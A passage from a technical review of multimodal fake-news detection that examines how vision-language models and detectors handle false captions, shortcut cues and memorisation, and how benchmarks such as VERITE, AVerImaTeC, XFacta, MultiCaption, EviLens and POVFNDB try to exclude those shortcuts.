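The questions are partly responsible for how bad that figure looks, because many of them ask what is usual. One asks what food people usually heat in a microwave, and the benchmark's correct answer is ice cream. A model that answers "leftovers" has answered the question as written. This would explain why GPT-5.1 got only 26.3% with no text. It would also explain the odd result that adding a false sentence raised the other five models' scores. The prompt that includes the sentence also says to prioritise the picture, which makes it clearer that the question is about this particular scene. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%, and that instruction is a more believable cause than the false sentence.

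The wording of the false text also matters a great deal. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o regenerate the text for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on the resulting pairs.

The ordinary photographs give cleaner evidence. In these, the picture matches common sense and the false sentence contradicts both, so answering with what is usual can't lower a model's score. GPT-5.1's score still fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with false text. The text does override the picture, but far less completely than the headline number implies.

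A warning that the text might be fabricated raised GPT-5.1's score on the odd pictures from 7.9% to 48.5%, and an instruction to discard conflicting text raised it to 57.3%. The best single prompt told the model to list the visual and the textual evidence separately before answering, and it raised the score to 73.5%. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL Thinking, but it lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20.5 points, Qwen3-VL Instruct by 22.3 and Kimi K2.5 by 9.8. Lai and Huang suggest that free-form reasoning can let a model rationalise the text.

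With a simpler two-call version, GPT-5.1 scored 11.8%, almost no improvement. In the first call, the model described the picture. In the second, it answered the question using the description and the text, without strong instructions to trust the description. Unless the descriptions were wrong, the model must often have answered from the false sentence despite having an accurate description of the picture.

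GPT-5.1 did best when the text was hidden from the describing step, scoring 20.5 points higher than when that step had the text. Four other models gained between 3.5 and 8.2 points, and Kimi K2.5 lost 5.2. A detector could use the same design by describing the picture before it receives the caption, but a general description may leave out the one detail that matters. Lai and Huang's models had the question to guide them. For similar guidance, a detector would probably need to turn the caption into neutral questions first, such as which flag is on the uniform.

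A fact-checking system also shouldn't always favour the picture over the text. In the Kursk case, a written article exposed the error. Lai and Huang make a similar point about ambiguous or deceptive images. A system needs to distrust the caption while giving weight to a reliable article, but the planted titles in DriftBench showed how easily a model can trust an unreliable one.

### A deepfake score that ended the search

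When Sagar and colleagues added a deepfake detector's scores to the fact-checking system they tested, its F1 fell. The system's records of individual cases show one way this can happen.

In this system, a language model chooses tools such as web search and image analysis, and collects evidence about the text and the image separately. Each search has a limited number of steps and stops early if its quality multiplied by the model's confidence passes a threshold. Two agents then debate the evidence, one as a sceptic and one as a supporter, and a judge gives the verdict. In the version with the deepfake detector, the evidence includes the detector's score from the start.

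In one case somebody had swapped a face in the picture, but the text with it was accurate. The deepfake detector rated the picture as real with high confidence. That score led the system to stop analysing the image early, and it outweighed other evidence. Both agents cited it in the debate, and the judge called the post real.

This failure differs slightly from the one in the Kursk post, where a genuine photograph accompanied a false claim. Here the detector failed at exactly the task it was built for, and a correct score would have settled the case.

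Misplaced trust in "real" scores can't fully explain the lower F1. It would make the system miss more falsehoods, but on MMFakeBench the system also raised more false alarms. Sagar and colleagues don't name the language model or say which of their five deepfake detectors they added, so it's hard to judge whether a current model would use the score more sensibly. They recommend treating such scores as optional hints. A cautious system could use a score as a reason to search further, but never as a reason to stop searching.

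### Three detectors that look for conflicts

Several detectors from 2026 are described as reasoning about contradictions between text and image. Chen, Li and colleagues presented the highest-scoring one, MMRGV, at that year's AAAI conference in *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification*. MMRGV reached 99.72% accuracy on Twitter, 96.63% on Weibo and 87.72% on GossipCop.

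MMRGV uses Qwen2-VL-72B, a 2024 model, to write three rationales for each post. One is about the text, one is about the image, and one is about whether the two are consistent, including in time, place and people. Smaller networks then "verify" the rationales and combine them with the post to produce a label.

During training, a rationale is verified only by checking whether its conclusion matches the post's label. A rationale that reaches "false" through an invented detail therefore counts as correct if the post is labelled false. A rationale that concludes "undetermined" always counts as incorrect, even when the post doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, "undetermined" would be the honest answer given only the Kursk photograph and caption, but the training would teach the network to discount it.

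The rationale also has less influence on the label than the name suggests. Chen and colleagues combine the features of a rationale, $R$, with the features of the matching part of the post, $X$, as follows:

$$R' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(RW_q)(XW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) XW_v$$

The $W$ terms are learned weights and $d$ is the number of features. The rationale appears only inside the softmax, which produces the weights for a weighted sum of the post's own features, $X$. This sum is then multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rationale's content. The classifier therefore receives mostly the post itself, and the rationale controls the emphasis. For the image rationale, $X$ consists of features of the picture, which a network could use to recognise a picture from its training data.

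The VMU-Twitter collection has only 514 images, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an image-only detector beat multimodal ones on it even when the test images were new. Chen and colleagues split 14,195 tweets 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, with the same proportion of false posts in each. If their tweets include all 514 images, each picture has about 28 tweets on average, and this split would put about 17 of them in the training set. Balancing the labels doesn't keep tweets with the same picture in the same set. If those tweets also share a label, as they usually would when the picture is the fake part, a lookup table of pictures and labels could come close to 99.72%.

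This means the score can't rule out that MMRGV memorised pictures, though it doesn't prove that either. A simple way to find out would be to keep all the tweets with the same picture together, in either the training set or the test set. The GossipCop result is more modest, because 78% of those posts are real and a program that always answered "real" would score within ten points of MMRGV.

The second detector, *DIVER* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2026), saves computing time by inspecting the picture closely only when it seems to disagree with the text. CLIP measures the similarity between the picture and the claims in the text. When the similarity is above a threshold, which worked best at 0.29, DIVER skips the tools that transcribe lettering and describe details. This is a weakness because a false caption that suits its picture would avoid close inspection, as the Kursk post very likely would.

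In one of the paper's examples, a caption places Brad Pitt at the Golden Globe Awards, but DIVER's text-reading tool finds "TEAM USA" on the scarves in the picture, which is a good reason to reject the caption. However, the classifier that produces DIVER's label also receives features describing the text's style, including its sensationalism, so the example doesn't establish that the lettering determined the label. Running the post again with the lettering erased would show whether it did.

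Zhou and colleagues evaluate DIVER by its accuracy on ordinary test sets, by removing its components, and by examples. They report 95.8% accuracy on Weibo in their results table, but 94.8% in their text. Qwen3-8B, a language model that takes only text, scores 93.6% in the same table. The pictures can therefore account for at most about two points of DIVER's accuracy on this dataset, whose real posts come from a news agency and may be recognisable by their prose. Removing the visual evidence lowers DIVER's accuracy to 91.6%, below Qwen3-8B's score. This drop shows that the trained system relies on the component, but not that the component finds contradictions.

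Unlike the other two papers, *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector with a fine-tuned version of the model it builds on. That model, Qwen3-VL-8B from 2025, reached 91.69% accuracy after fine-tuning on Pheme, a collection of social media posts for rumour detection. The paper's detector, MLCCD, takes the vectors from inside the model's layers and computes separate features for agreement and disagreement between text and image. It reached 93.25%.

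The researchers also wrote an accurate four-part description of each picture from 100 real posts, with help from the language model GPT-6.1 Sol. They then changed one short phrase at a time so that it contradicted the picture. As a control, they made changes that kept the meaning, such as replacing "shown" with "pictured".

| Test item | Number | Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B correct | MLCCD correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
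| Wrong object | 100 | 23% | 50% |
| Wrong scene | 100 | 23% | 52% |
| Wrong event | 100 | 14% | 34% |
| Other wrong detail | 100 | 14% | 33% |
| All contradictions | 400 | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| Harmless changes | 400 | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model caught 78% of the fake posts in the Pheme test set but only 18.5% of these contradictions, all of which anyone could find by looking at the picture. It had evidently learned to recognise Pheme's fake posts largely from other cues. MLCCD caught more than twice as many contradictions, yet its accuracy on Pheme was only 1.6 points higher. If Qian and colleagues had reported only accuracy, readers would not have known how many contradictions the fine-tuned model missed or how much better MLCCD was at catching them.

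The descriptions aren't much like social media posts, which may have made the test harder. Both detectors accepted every accurate description as real, perhaps because they treat plain descriptive prose as a sign of truth. MLCCD's scores give some support to this. Compared with a harmless change, a contradiction raised its score for "fake" by an average of 4.84 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 126. Most verdicts still stayed at "real", so many of the descriptions must have started with extremely low scores for "fake".

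Replacing the pictures helps show whether MLCCD was responding to them or to something odd in the altered wording. When the researchers used plain grey images instead, the difference shrank from 4.84 to 0.96. With pictures from other posts, it shrank from 4.70 to 1.02. About a fifth of the response therefore remains without the right picture and may come from the wording. The rest depends on the image, which is better evidence that MLCCD compares the text with the picture than any accuracy figure.

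Even a detector with a perfect result would do only part of a fact-checker's job. The rules for writing the descriptions excluded any name, date or place not verifiable from the picture alone, so a detector could find all 400 contradictions and still accept the Kursk post.

### Whether the explanation produced the verdict

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually led to the verdict. A model can learn to write convincing arguments from examples, so readers can judge plausibility from the text alone but need an experiment to test faithfulness.

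ReVR, a system by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), sometimes writes a rationale only after it has reached its verdict, so the rationale can't have contributed to the verdict. The system uses Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from February 2026, to develop a library of questions for checking news, such as whether the people named in the text match those in the picture. For a new post, one part of the system picks three questions, answers them and writes a rationale with a verdict. Another part scores the post on every question and passes the scores to a trained classifier, which gives its own verdict. When the two verdicts differ, a third component chooses between them. If it chooses the classifier's, the system then prompts Qwen3.5-Plus to explain that verdict, so a reader sees a rationale either way.

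The classifier also receives a record of each question's results in training, including whether its answers tended towards "fake" and how often they matched the labels. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but it can also carry over patterns specific to one dataset. Without the record, accuracy falls by about four points on each of three benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues report that ReVR transfers well to new data. Trained on one benchmark and tested on another, it averages a macro F1 of 68.5%, compared with 49.0% for the best earlier detector. But in their own results, Qwen3.5-Plus, prompted directly without training on these benchmarks, has F1 scores of 71.2% on MMFakeBench, 69.4% on AMG and 75.7% on MiRAGeNews. If the two tables use the same kind of F1, the untrained model would average 72.1% over the same six transfers and beat ReVR in four of them. Although ReVR's questions sound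 reasonable, what it learned from one dataset's labels mostly failed to help on the next.

When the reasoning comes before the verdict, a tester can alter it. Let $x$ be the post with its evidence, $r$ the reasoning that the model wrote, and $r'$ a changed version with an error inserted, the ending removed, or the whole text replaced by reasoning about another post. The tester then compares

$$P(\text{false} \mid x, r) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{false} \mid x, r')$$

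If the two probabilities are nearly equal for substantial changes, the written reasoning had little to do with the verdict.

In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, one model wrote an assessment of whether the picture was needed, and a second model, a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, used it to produce the verdict. The second model had never received such assessments in training. With the fact-checkers' evidence, its accuracy was 56.3% without an assessment and 61.2% with one, so the written text did affect its verdicts. But a bare yes or no about the picture, from a separately trained version of the first model, already raised accuracy to 59.9%, so most of the gain didn't require an argument. With retrieved evidence, the argument seems to have mattered more, since accuracy was 47.7% without an assessment, 51.7% with a yes or no, and 54.6% with the full text.

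With the fact-checkers' evidence, the second model reached 55.3% when trained to write its own justification before the verdict, slightly below the 56.3% it reached by answering directly.

Another way to make an explanation matter is to make it the only source of information about the picture. In Lai and Huang's two-step design, the answering step receives a written description instead of the picture, so a person can read the description and find the error. The answer may still come from the accompanying text or from general knowledge, as GPT-5.1's 11.8% suggests.

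A model's stated reasoning can also be faithful without the model having checked the claim against evidence. A model could write "the photograph doesn't match the event" because the caption is alarmist, and then base its verdict on that sentence. Altering the sentence would change the verdict, so the model would pass the test for faithfulness. In the face-swap case, the agents cited the deepfake score that led them to the wrong verdict. Their explanation was probably faithful, and a human reader could have spotted the bad reason.

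A tester therefore has to change the evidence as well as the reasoning. Suppose a model rejects the Kursk post and explains that the photograph appeared in an article from June 2020. The tester changes only the article's date, to May 2022, and its location, to Kursk, then runs the model again. If the model now accepts the post and cites the new details, the first verdict probably depended on the article. If it still rejects the post but gives a different reason, the first explanation was incomplete at best. The first verdict may also have rested on a second good reason, so the tester would need to remove that one too. In a second test, the tester restores the original evidence and removes only "Oh no!" from the caption. If that reverses the verdict, the exclamation affected the decision, even if the explanation mentions only the article.

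## Benchmarks built so that one input should not suffice

Changing an article's date or deleting an exclamation tests a detector on one post at a time. To test hundreds of posts this way, researchers have to build the comparison into the dataset, so that a detector relying on a familiar shortcut fails without anyone altering its input. Several groups have tried this since 2023, and their benchmarks exclude different shortcuts.

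### How VERITE reuses images and captions

Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE, the source of the three Murmansk bridge pairs, after finding that detectors given only the image or only the text could outperform detectors given both on VMU-Twitter and COSMOS. They started from 260 Snopes articles and 78 Reuters articles about miscaptioned images. Each article supplied a photograph, the false caption that had circulated with it, and a true caption. They kept an article only if the false claim misrepresented something about the photograph itself, which excluded one-sided falsehoods such as the claim about dead voters.

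Each out-of-context pair uses a photograph found by searching Google for images with keywords from the true caption. The photograph seems to fit the caption but shows something else. The benchmark has 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned pairs and 324 out-of-context pairs.

Papadopoulos and colleagues reuse photographs and captions in different pairings, a method they call "modality balancing". Each original photograph appears once with its true caption and once with the false one, so, as with the Murmansk bridge, recognising the photograph isn't enough to determine the label. Each true caption appears with its own photograph and, in 324 of the 338 cases, also with a substitute.

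The researchers also edited the captions. They removed words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly", which often appear in fact-checkers' summaries of false claims and which a detector could learn as signs of falsehood. They reworded each false caption to follow the grammar of its true counterpart and corrected the spelling of both. They also avoided watermarked images, looking for cleaner copies where necessary.

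VERITE excludes one-sided falsehoods, which made up about half of the COSMOS pairs that Papadopoulos and colleagues sampled. A detector could therefore score perfectly on VERITE and still be useless for a large share of what fact-checkers deal with.

### A best score of 52.1%

In 2023 the researchers trained detectors to sort VERITE's pairs into the three classes. The training data came from elsewhere. It combined out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings with miscaptioned pairs made in up to two ways, by swapping names, places or dates in real captions and by attaching misleading Reddit captions to news photographs. These are the best accuracies across eight training mixtures:

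| Input | Best accuracy on VERITE |
|---|---:|
| Image only | 37.5% |
| Caption only | 43.7% |
| Both, joined end to end | 51.1% |
| Both, combined by attention | 52.1% |

Always answering "true" would score 33.8%. The detector that scored 52.1% overall recognised 70.7% of the true pairs and 52.2% of the out-of-context pairs, but only 33.4% of the miscaptioned ones.

On VERITE, detectors given both the image and the caption clearly beat those given only one, which hadn't happened on VMU-Twitter or COSMOS. Balancing probably explains part of this, but the single-input scores may also be low because none of these detectors trained on VERITE. A caption-only detector trained on the Reddit captions scored 90.1% on held-out pairs of the same kind. Its poor result on VERITE could mean that VERITE's captions contain no useful cue, or that they contain a different cue from the one it learned.

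### What balancing leaves open

VERITE reuses only the true captions and the original photographs. The false captions appear only in miscaptioned pairs, and the substitute photographs only in out-of-context pairs. A detector that could recognise every false caption from its text alone, and called everything else true, would therefore be wrong only on the 324 out-of-context pairs.

| Perfect cue | True pairs correct | Miscaptioned pairs correct | Out-of-context pairs correct | Total out of 1,000 |
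|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In the caption | 338 | 338 | 0 | 676 |
| In the image | 338 | 0 | 324 | 662 |
| One in each | 338 | 338 | 324 | 1,000 |

These totals follow arithmetically from the construction, and no detector has come near them with a single input. But they mean that a score of 65% on VERITE, for example, wouldn't by itself prove that a detector needs both inputs. The last row is a bigger problem, because a detector could get every pair right by looking separately for a suspicious caption and a suspicious image, without ever comparing the two.

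Captions and images could each plausibly provide such cues. Snopes and Reuters had already debunked every false caption in VERITE, so a language model trained on those articles might recognise the claim without the picture. The original images had circulated online as part of a hoax, while the substitutes came from image searches, so the two groups might differ in compression or source, though nobody seems to have measured this.

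To complete the design, each false caption would need a photograph that it describes accurately. One could exist for the Kursk bridge caption, because a bridge in Kursk did collapse. Many hoaxes describe events that never happened, so no such photograph exists for them.

Some studies undo VERITE's balancing by splitting it into two tests, true against miscaptioned and true against out-of-context. In the first test, each photograph appears once on each side, so the image alone can't help a detector, but a detector could score 100% from the captions alone if they contained a perfect cue. Papadopoulos and colleagues got their best result on this test, 64.8%, from a caption-only detector. A network that combined caption and image by attention scored 58.4% with the same training data, and MUSE, which used retrieved evidence, scored 51.2%. So even after the editing, something in the captions still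 helped to separate true from false, whether leftover style or implausibility. The researchers advise against the split, especially for miscaptioned images.

Later studies, including Ni's, have usually used two labels for VERITE instead of three, so their scores can't be compared with the 52.1%. The highest scores come from *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on a subset of VERITE. The model classified 80.1% of the pairs correctly without evidence and 91.9% with evidence from web searches.

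The published figures imply that about half of the subset was true. If the rest kept VERITE's ratio of miscaptioned to out-of-context pairs, a perfect caption cue would reach about 75.5% and a perfect image cue about 74.5%. GPT-4o's 80.1% is above both ceilings, so it probably used both inputs, although it may not have compared them. It may also have memorised the answers, since VERITE's articles end in January 2023 and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023.

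### Credit only with evidence

AVerImaTeC instead gives no credit for a verdict without evidence. It has 1,297 real-world claims with images. For each claim, annotators wrote about three questions a fact-checker would need to answer, then answered them from web pages published before the claim. This date limit excludes most leaked evidence, because a fact-check normally appears after the claim it checks.

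For the 2026 contest, Cao and colleagues also supplied a store of pages and images for each claim, so that entrants didn't have to pay for searches. The store leaves out fact-checking sites and includes decoys, which the organisers found by searching with altered names, dates and events. A system that picks pages only because they are on the same subject as the claim will tend to pick some of the decoys.

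Most of the claims are labelled refuted. In the test set of 352 claims, about 275 are refuted, 49 supported, 21 lacking enough evidence and 7 conflicting. In the training set, 95.3% are refuted. Ullrich and Drchal, who built one of the entries, call an accuracy-based score on such data problematic. A system that found adequate evidence for every claim, ignored it and answered "refuted" each time would score 0.781. The winning entry, from the team HUMANE, scored 0.5455.

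The results for each verdict show which systems might be doing something like this. The figures are the share of claims for which a system got the verdict right and found enough evidence:

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HUMANE | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
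| REVEAL | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

HUMANE did better on supported claims than on refuted ones, so it wasn't exploiting the imbalance. REVEAL scored almost entirely on refuted claims and not at all on supported ones. HUMANE got none of the 21 "not enough evidence" claims right, which is discouraging because a careful checker ought to do well on them.

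Requiring evidence also doesn't establish that the evidence produced the verdict. A model could have learned in training that a claim is false, then retrieved pages to support that answer. To test for this, Cao and colleagues separated the 22 test claims that appeared after January 2025, when the training data ends for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model HUMANE used. If HUMANE relied on memorised verdicts, it should have done worse on these newer claims, but it scored 0.7273 on them and 0.5333 on the older ones. They suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. That may be right, but 0.7273 is 16 claims out of 22, and a sample that small can't rule out a sizeable effect of memorisation on the other 330.

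The evidence score agrees only weakly with human judgement. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, produces the score by comparing a system's evidence with what the annotators found. When people rated how well the same evidence covered the annotators' findings, their ratings correlated at 0.50 with each other but at only 0.31 with the automatic score. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation with the automatic score was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, which the raters often thought was enough, while the reference evidence sometimes included pictures.

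It is unclear how much the contest depends on pictures. Ullrich and Drchal's system, AIC CTU, came third. In one experiment on the development set, its combined score was 0.31 when it submitted only answers as evidence, and 0.39 when it added the questions and image references. Ullrich and Drchal expected a larger gap, because reverse image search supplied 53.9% of the annotators' evidence. But the experiment changed two things at once, and both versions used reverse image search, so it doesn't show what the search contributed.

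### News that the model hasn't met

XFacta uses recent posts to keep models from relying on memory. Xiao and colleagues collected 2,400 posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025, all after GPT-4o's training data ends. Half are real posts from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The other half are false posts flagged by BBC journalists or Community Notes, X's system of user corrections. The researchers matched the two halves by topic and used an algorithm to choose real posts whose images were, as a group, similar to those in the false posts.

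They then compared GPT-4o's accuracy on XFacta with its accuracy on subsets of three older datasets:

| Dataset | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Snopes and Reuters claims (2019) | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| VERITE | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| XFacta | 70.5% | 89.5% |

Memory probably explains much of the difference in the first column. But GPT-4o still scored 70.5% on events it could not have remembered, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that margin may be legitimate, since a model can detect a badly faked picture or an impossible claim, and some may come from cues. Without evidence, GPT-4o tended to label posts fake, doing so for 90% of the false ones and 49% of the real ones.

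With evidence, accuracy on real posts rose from 51% to 98%, while accuracy on false posts fell from 90% to 81%. The real posts come from four large news organisations, and other outlets will usually have covered the same story. A detector could therefore do well by answering "real" whenever a search for the caption finds matching coverage. This rule fails on out-of-context pairs, where the caption may be true. In an experiment on 240 of the posts, GPT-4o's accuracy on false posts with an out-of-context image fell from 93.8% to 77.1% when it received text found by searching for the caption, and to 83.3% when it received text found by reverse image search.

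The origin of the real posts is also the benchmark's main weakness. Even with topics and images matched, rumour-spreaders and BBC editors write differently, so a detector could rely on style. Xiao and colleagues report no detector trained on the text alone, which would test this. Weibo has the same weakness. However, XFacta doesn't seem to share the cues of older datasets. Four detectors trained on other collections scored between 51.7% and 57.2% on it, whereas the best system, built on GPT-4o with searches, reached 88.8%.

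A good checker would lose points on some of the labels. Xiao and colleagues noticed that reputable outlets sometimes illustrate a story with a photograph of an unrelated event. They label these posts real because the outlet didn't mean to mislead. When they had GPT-4o assess each kind of evidence separately, it lost points for flagging some of these photographs. The researchers consider GPT-4o's strictness useful.

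XFacta's protection against memorisation is also temporary, because training data from after April 2025 may include these posts and their corrections. Xiao and colleagues propose to keep adding new posts, with their detector assessing each one first and people checking the result. In a trial with 500 posts from June and July 2025, the detector marked 265 as fake. This process saves reviewers time, but they start from the detector's verdict and explanation, so they are probably least likely to notice mistakes that come with a convincing explanation.

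### Two captions for one picture

Once a search has found where a photograph came from, a checker still has to decide whether the caption contradicts what the search found. MUSE, which measures only similarity, failed at this step. *MultiCaption* (Martins Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) isolates the step with a dataset of 11,088 pairs of claims in 64 languages. The claims in each pair are about the same picture or video, and the pair is labelled by whether both can be true of it. In 3,219 of the pairs, the two claims contradict each other.

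The test set has roughly equal numbers of contradictory and compatible pairs at most levels of similarity between the two texts, so a detector that treats similar wording as agreement should do little better than chance. This is the only benchmark here designed to prevent the shortcut behind MUSE's scores.

Martins Frade and colleagues also removed pairs in which one text openly denies the other, with a phrase such as "This image is not from France". When they searched COSMOS for the negation expressions used in this filter, they found at least one in 56% of its out-of-context pairs.

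Fine-tuned language models did best, with Gemma reaching the top F1 of 0.917. Before fine-tuning, Gemma had labelled every pair contradictory. Compatible pairs join two claims that circulated online, while contradictory pairs join one such claim to the title of a fact-checking article. Gemma may therefore have improved by learning to find contradictions, or by learning to recognise how fact-check titles are written, without using the claim paired with them.

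The results for Mistral, another of the models, weakly suggest this. Fine-tuning on English versions of the pairs raised its accuracy on MultiCaption from 64.4% to 91.0%, but on COSMOS only from 82.3% to 83.4%. The open denials in COSMOS may have left less to learn, so the contrast isn't conclusive. A better test would be to give a model only one of the two texts, since its score should then fall to about 50% if both texts are needed.

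MultiCaption also never uses the picture. Even a detector that scored perfectly on it would need some other way to find the true caption and confirm that both texts concern the same image. CLASH, a 2025 benchmark by Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko that Martins Frade and colleagues mention, covers contradictions between an image and a text. Such a test suits errors visible in the picture, such as the wrong flag on a uniform, but not a wrong date that the picture doesn't show.

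### Synthetic images that are true

A benchmark can also remove the caption. *EVISCENE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EviLens, which gives a system one image and a general instruction to verify it. The system must decide whether evidence supports or refutes the situation shown, and explain why. The 10,174 images include posters, scoreboards and invented meetings between real people. For one image of a museum, the evidence has to distinguish the museum's opening from a stage of its construction. Many images contain text, so a false statement can be inside the picture, which Dufour and colleagues found was common in real misinformation.

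Most of the images are synthetic. The researchers made 2,073 supported images by having image generators illustrate documented facts. They generated another 6,173 refuted images by altering a detail of a documented situation or inventing an event. The remaining 1,928 images came from the web. Because some synthetic images are supported, a detector can't simply equate "synthetic" with "false", a cue that apparently misled several models in DriftBench.

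Wang and colleagues report two scores. The first, balanced accuracy, is the average of accuracy on supported images and accuracy on refuted ones. The second is the share of all images for which the response gives the right verdict and states sufficient grounds for it. The agents in the table could search the web, run reverse image searches and open pages, but fact-checking sites were blocked.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Correct with sufficient grounds |
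|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, image only | 75.87% | 3.67% |
| GPT-5.5, agent | 78.13% | 50.49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, image only | 75.64% | 9.10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, agent | 81.57% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, image only | 65.70% | 1.70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained agent | 79.05% | 52.26% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy is nearly the same in the first two rows. On the 1,527 test images, it gave about 1,130 correct verdicts from the image alone, about 56 of them with sufficient grounds. As an agent, it gave about 1,149 correct verdicts, about 771 of them with sufficient grounds. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown this difference in grounds.

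The other verdicts may not have been guesses even though their grounds were missing, since a model may use a fact without stating it. Stated grounds can also be added after the verdict is reached, as with any explanation. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether the grounds were sufficient, but it was also one of the models tested and had helped select training examples for the Qwen agent with the highest score.

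A weaker version of the synthetic cue remains. In the test set, the researchers had generated 1,005 of the 1,150 refuted images, but only 233 of the 377 supported ones. A detector that labelled every generated image refuted and every other image supported would correctly classify 87.4% of the refuted images and 38.2% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 62.8%. This figure is again calculated from the counts, not measured.

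The rule is useless among generated images alone, but the trained Qwen agent still had a balanced accuracy of 76.75% on them, compared with 77.21% on web images. So its score doesn't depend on telling the two groups apart. The web images may have their own shortcut, however. Without any tools, Qwen3.5-9B had a balanced accuracy of 74.46% on them but gave sufficient grounds for only 3.46%. The refuted web images came from fact-checking sources, so the model may have memorised some of them.

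### Marking the reasons as well as the verdict

The video benchmark POVFNDB goes further in separating the verdict from the steps before it. Cui, Qi and colleagues built it from 3,624 real and fake news videos, with ten tasks for each (*Perception, Understanding and Reasoning*, 2025; presented at ACL 2026). Seven tasks test perception, such as finding when a key scene appears or telling original footage from text that the video's creator added. Two test whether the model understands the story. In the last, the model decides whether the video is fake and gives its reasons, which GPT-4 compares with a reference list.

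These are some results for the last task:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons given | Relevant details cited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 79.6% | 62.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.5% | 33.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.2% | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8% | 40.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 81.1% | 83.2% | 74.6% |

Cui and colleagues say that better reasons go with better verdicts. That holds loosely, but InternVL3-78B gave only a third of the reference reasons and still got more verdicts right than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which gave almost twice as many. Either InternVL reached many of its verdicts in some other way or it left its reasons out. (Gemini 2.5 Flash had an advantage here, because the annotation process started from its own output, which another model filtered and human experts then corrected.)

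The serious loophole is that features of a video's presentation can count as reasons for calling it fake. One fake video shows a freight train supposedly travelling from Yiwu in China to London. The fine-tuned model properly checks this claim and rejects it after identifying the logo of BNSF, a railway that operates only in North America. But in the same piece of reasoning, it also cites the "non-standard font" and text that covers half the screen.

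Cui and colleagues defend reasons of this second kind. They measured the colour and position of added text across the dataset and found differences between real and fake videos, some of the clearest being in red and yellow text. They treat these differences as confirming the models' reasons, and make the same argument about the number of camera angles. But differences between real and fake videos in one dataset are what make shortcuts work, and the colour of a caption is not evidence of where a train is going, so a model could improve its reasoning score by naming its shortcuts.

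It might not even name them correctly. In the perception tasks, the best model identified the colour of added text only 47.5% of the time.

### Which shortcuts each benchmark excludes

The table covers the test sets as their makers built them. "Partly" means that the design makes the shortcut less useful without removing it.

| Benchmark | Text alone | Image alone | Matching subject matter | Memory of the case | Leaked verdicts |
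|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITE | Partly: ceiling of 67.6% | Partly: ceiling of 66.2% | Partly: substitutes resemble the originals | No | Supplies no evidence |
| AVerImaTeC | Partly: no credit without evidence | Partly: no credit without evidence | Partly: decoy pages | No: only 22 recent test claims | Mostly: date limits, no fact-checking sites in the store |
| XFacta | Partly: matched topics, unmatched style | Partly: similar images in both classes | No | Only for models trained before 2024 | Partly: searches exclude the sites that supplied the data |
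| MultiCaption | No: fact-check titles only in contradictory pairs | Uses no images | Yes, between the two texts | No | Partly: no open denials |
| EviLens | Supplies no caption | Partly: synthetic images in both classes | Supplies no caption to match | No | Mostly: fact-checking sites blocked |
| POVFNDB | No | No | No | No | Supplies no evidence |

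## A test that would separate checking from correlation

None of these benchmarks keeps a post fixed, reverses the evidence about it and scores whether the detector's verdict also reverses. Researchers have run such tests on written claims since 2019, and an image-text version could reuse most of their components.

### Tests on written claims

FEVER is a dataset for checking short claims against sentences from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. Annotators had made the false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims.

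The researchers then built a symmetric test. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. In one set, the claims are that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor. The evidence is a line from his biography that calls him English and a copy that says "American" instead. Each claim is true according to one line and false according to the other, so neither the claim nor the evidence alone reveals the label. This is a matched set of four, with evidence in place of the image.

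NSMN, the leading FEVER system at the time, scored 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.7% on the newly written pairs. BERT's score fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar fall for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%.

The symmetric test has two weaknesses that a new test should avoid. Some sets change more than one fact, and in one, the evidence doesn't support the claim it is supposed to support. The claim is that Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15, but the evidence is that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, and it mentions neither Cuba nor his age.

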